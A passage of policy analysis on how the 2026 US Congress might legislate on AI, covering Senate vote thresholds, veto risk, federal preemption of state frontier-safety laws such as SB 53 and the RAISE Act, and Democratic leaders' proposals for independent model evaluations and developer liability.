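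Democrats can't pass their own law without Republican votes, though. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with 56 seats they would need four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House. Markey's bill against Trump's executive order and the Democrats' ban on preemption are therefore unlikely to become law before 2029.

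Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a veto could push Congress towards light regulation. The threat could equally lead to no law at all, in which case the states would keep their powers.

If there is a bargain, the obvious thing for Democrats to offer would be preemption, which Republicans and the White House have wanted since 2025. Some Democrats and Public First already accept it in exchange for strong federal rules. Before the election, supporters of preemption tried to get it without concessions or in exchange for rules modelled on SB 53, but they will now have to deal with a majority that wants more than that.

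The Democrats competing to lead that majority have made AI part of the contest. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked Chuck Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, for a plan that included outside evaluation of models and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors on their own. He did not mention state laws in his letter. Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluations and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

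Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats want guardrails soon. That hurry is a risk for the states, because Democrats may give up more on preemption to get a bill signed. How Congress negotiates could also matter. Hickok and Rotenberg blame the failure of earlier AI bills partly on the nine private forums that Schumer held, starting in 2023, where technology executives had extraordinary access to senators. Even if AI companies won little influence through elections, they would still have their lobbyists in a closed negotiation.

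Smith expects that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. For frontier safety, the details of such a standard would matter more than whether it preempts the states. A law like the FRONTIER Act would preempt most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but it would also let the federal government stop dangerous models, a power no state has managed to enact. If Congress kept the preemption clause but dropped the emergency orders and outside assessors to avoid a veto, the country could end up with weaker rules than Illinois has now.
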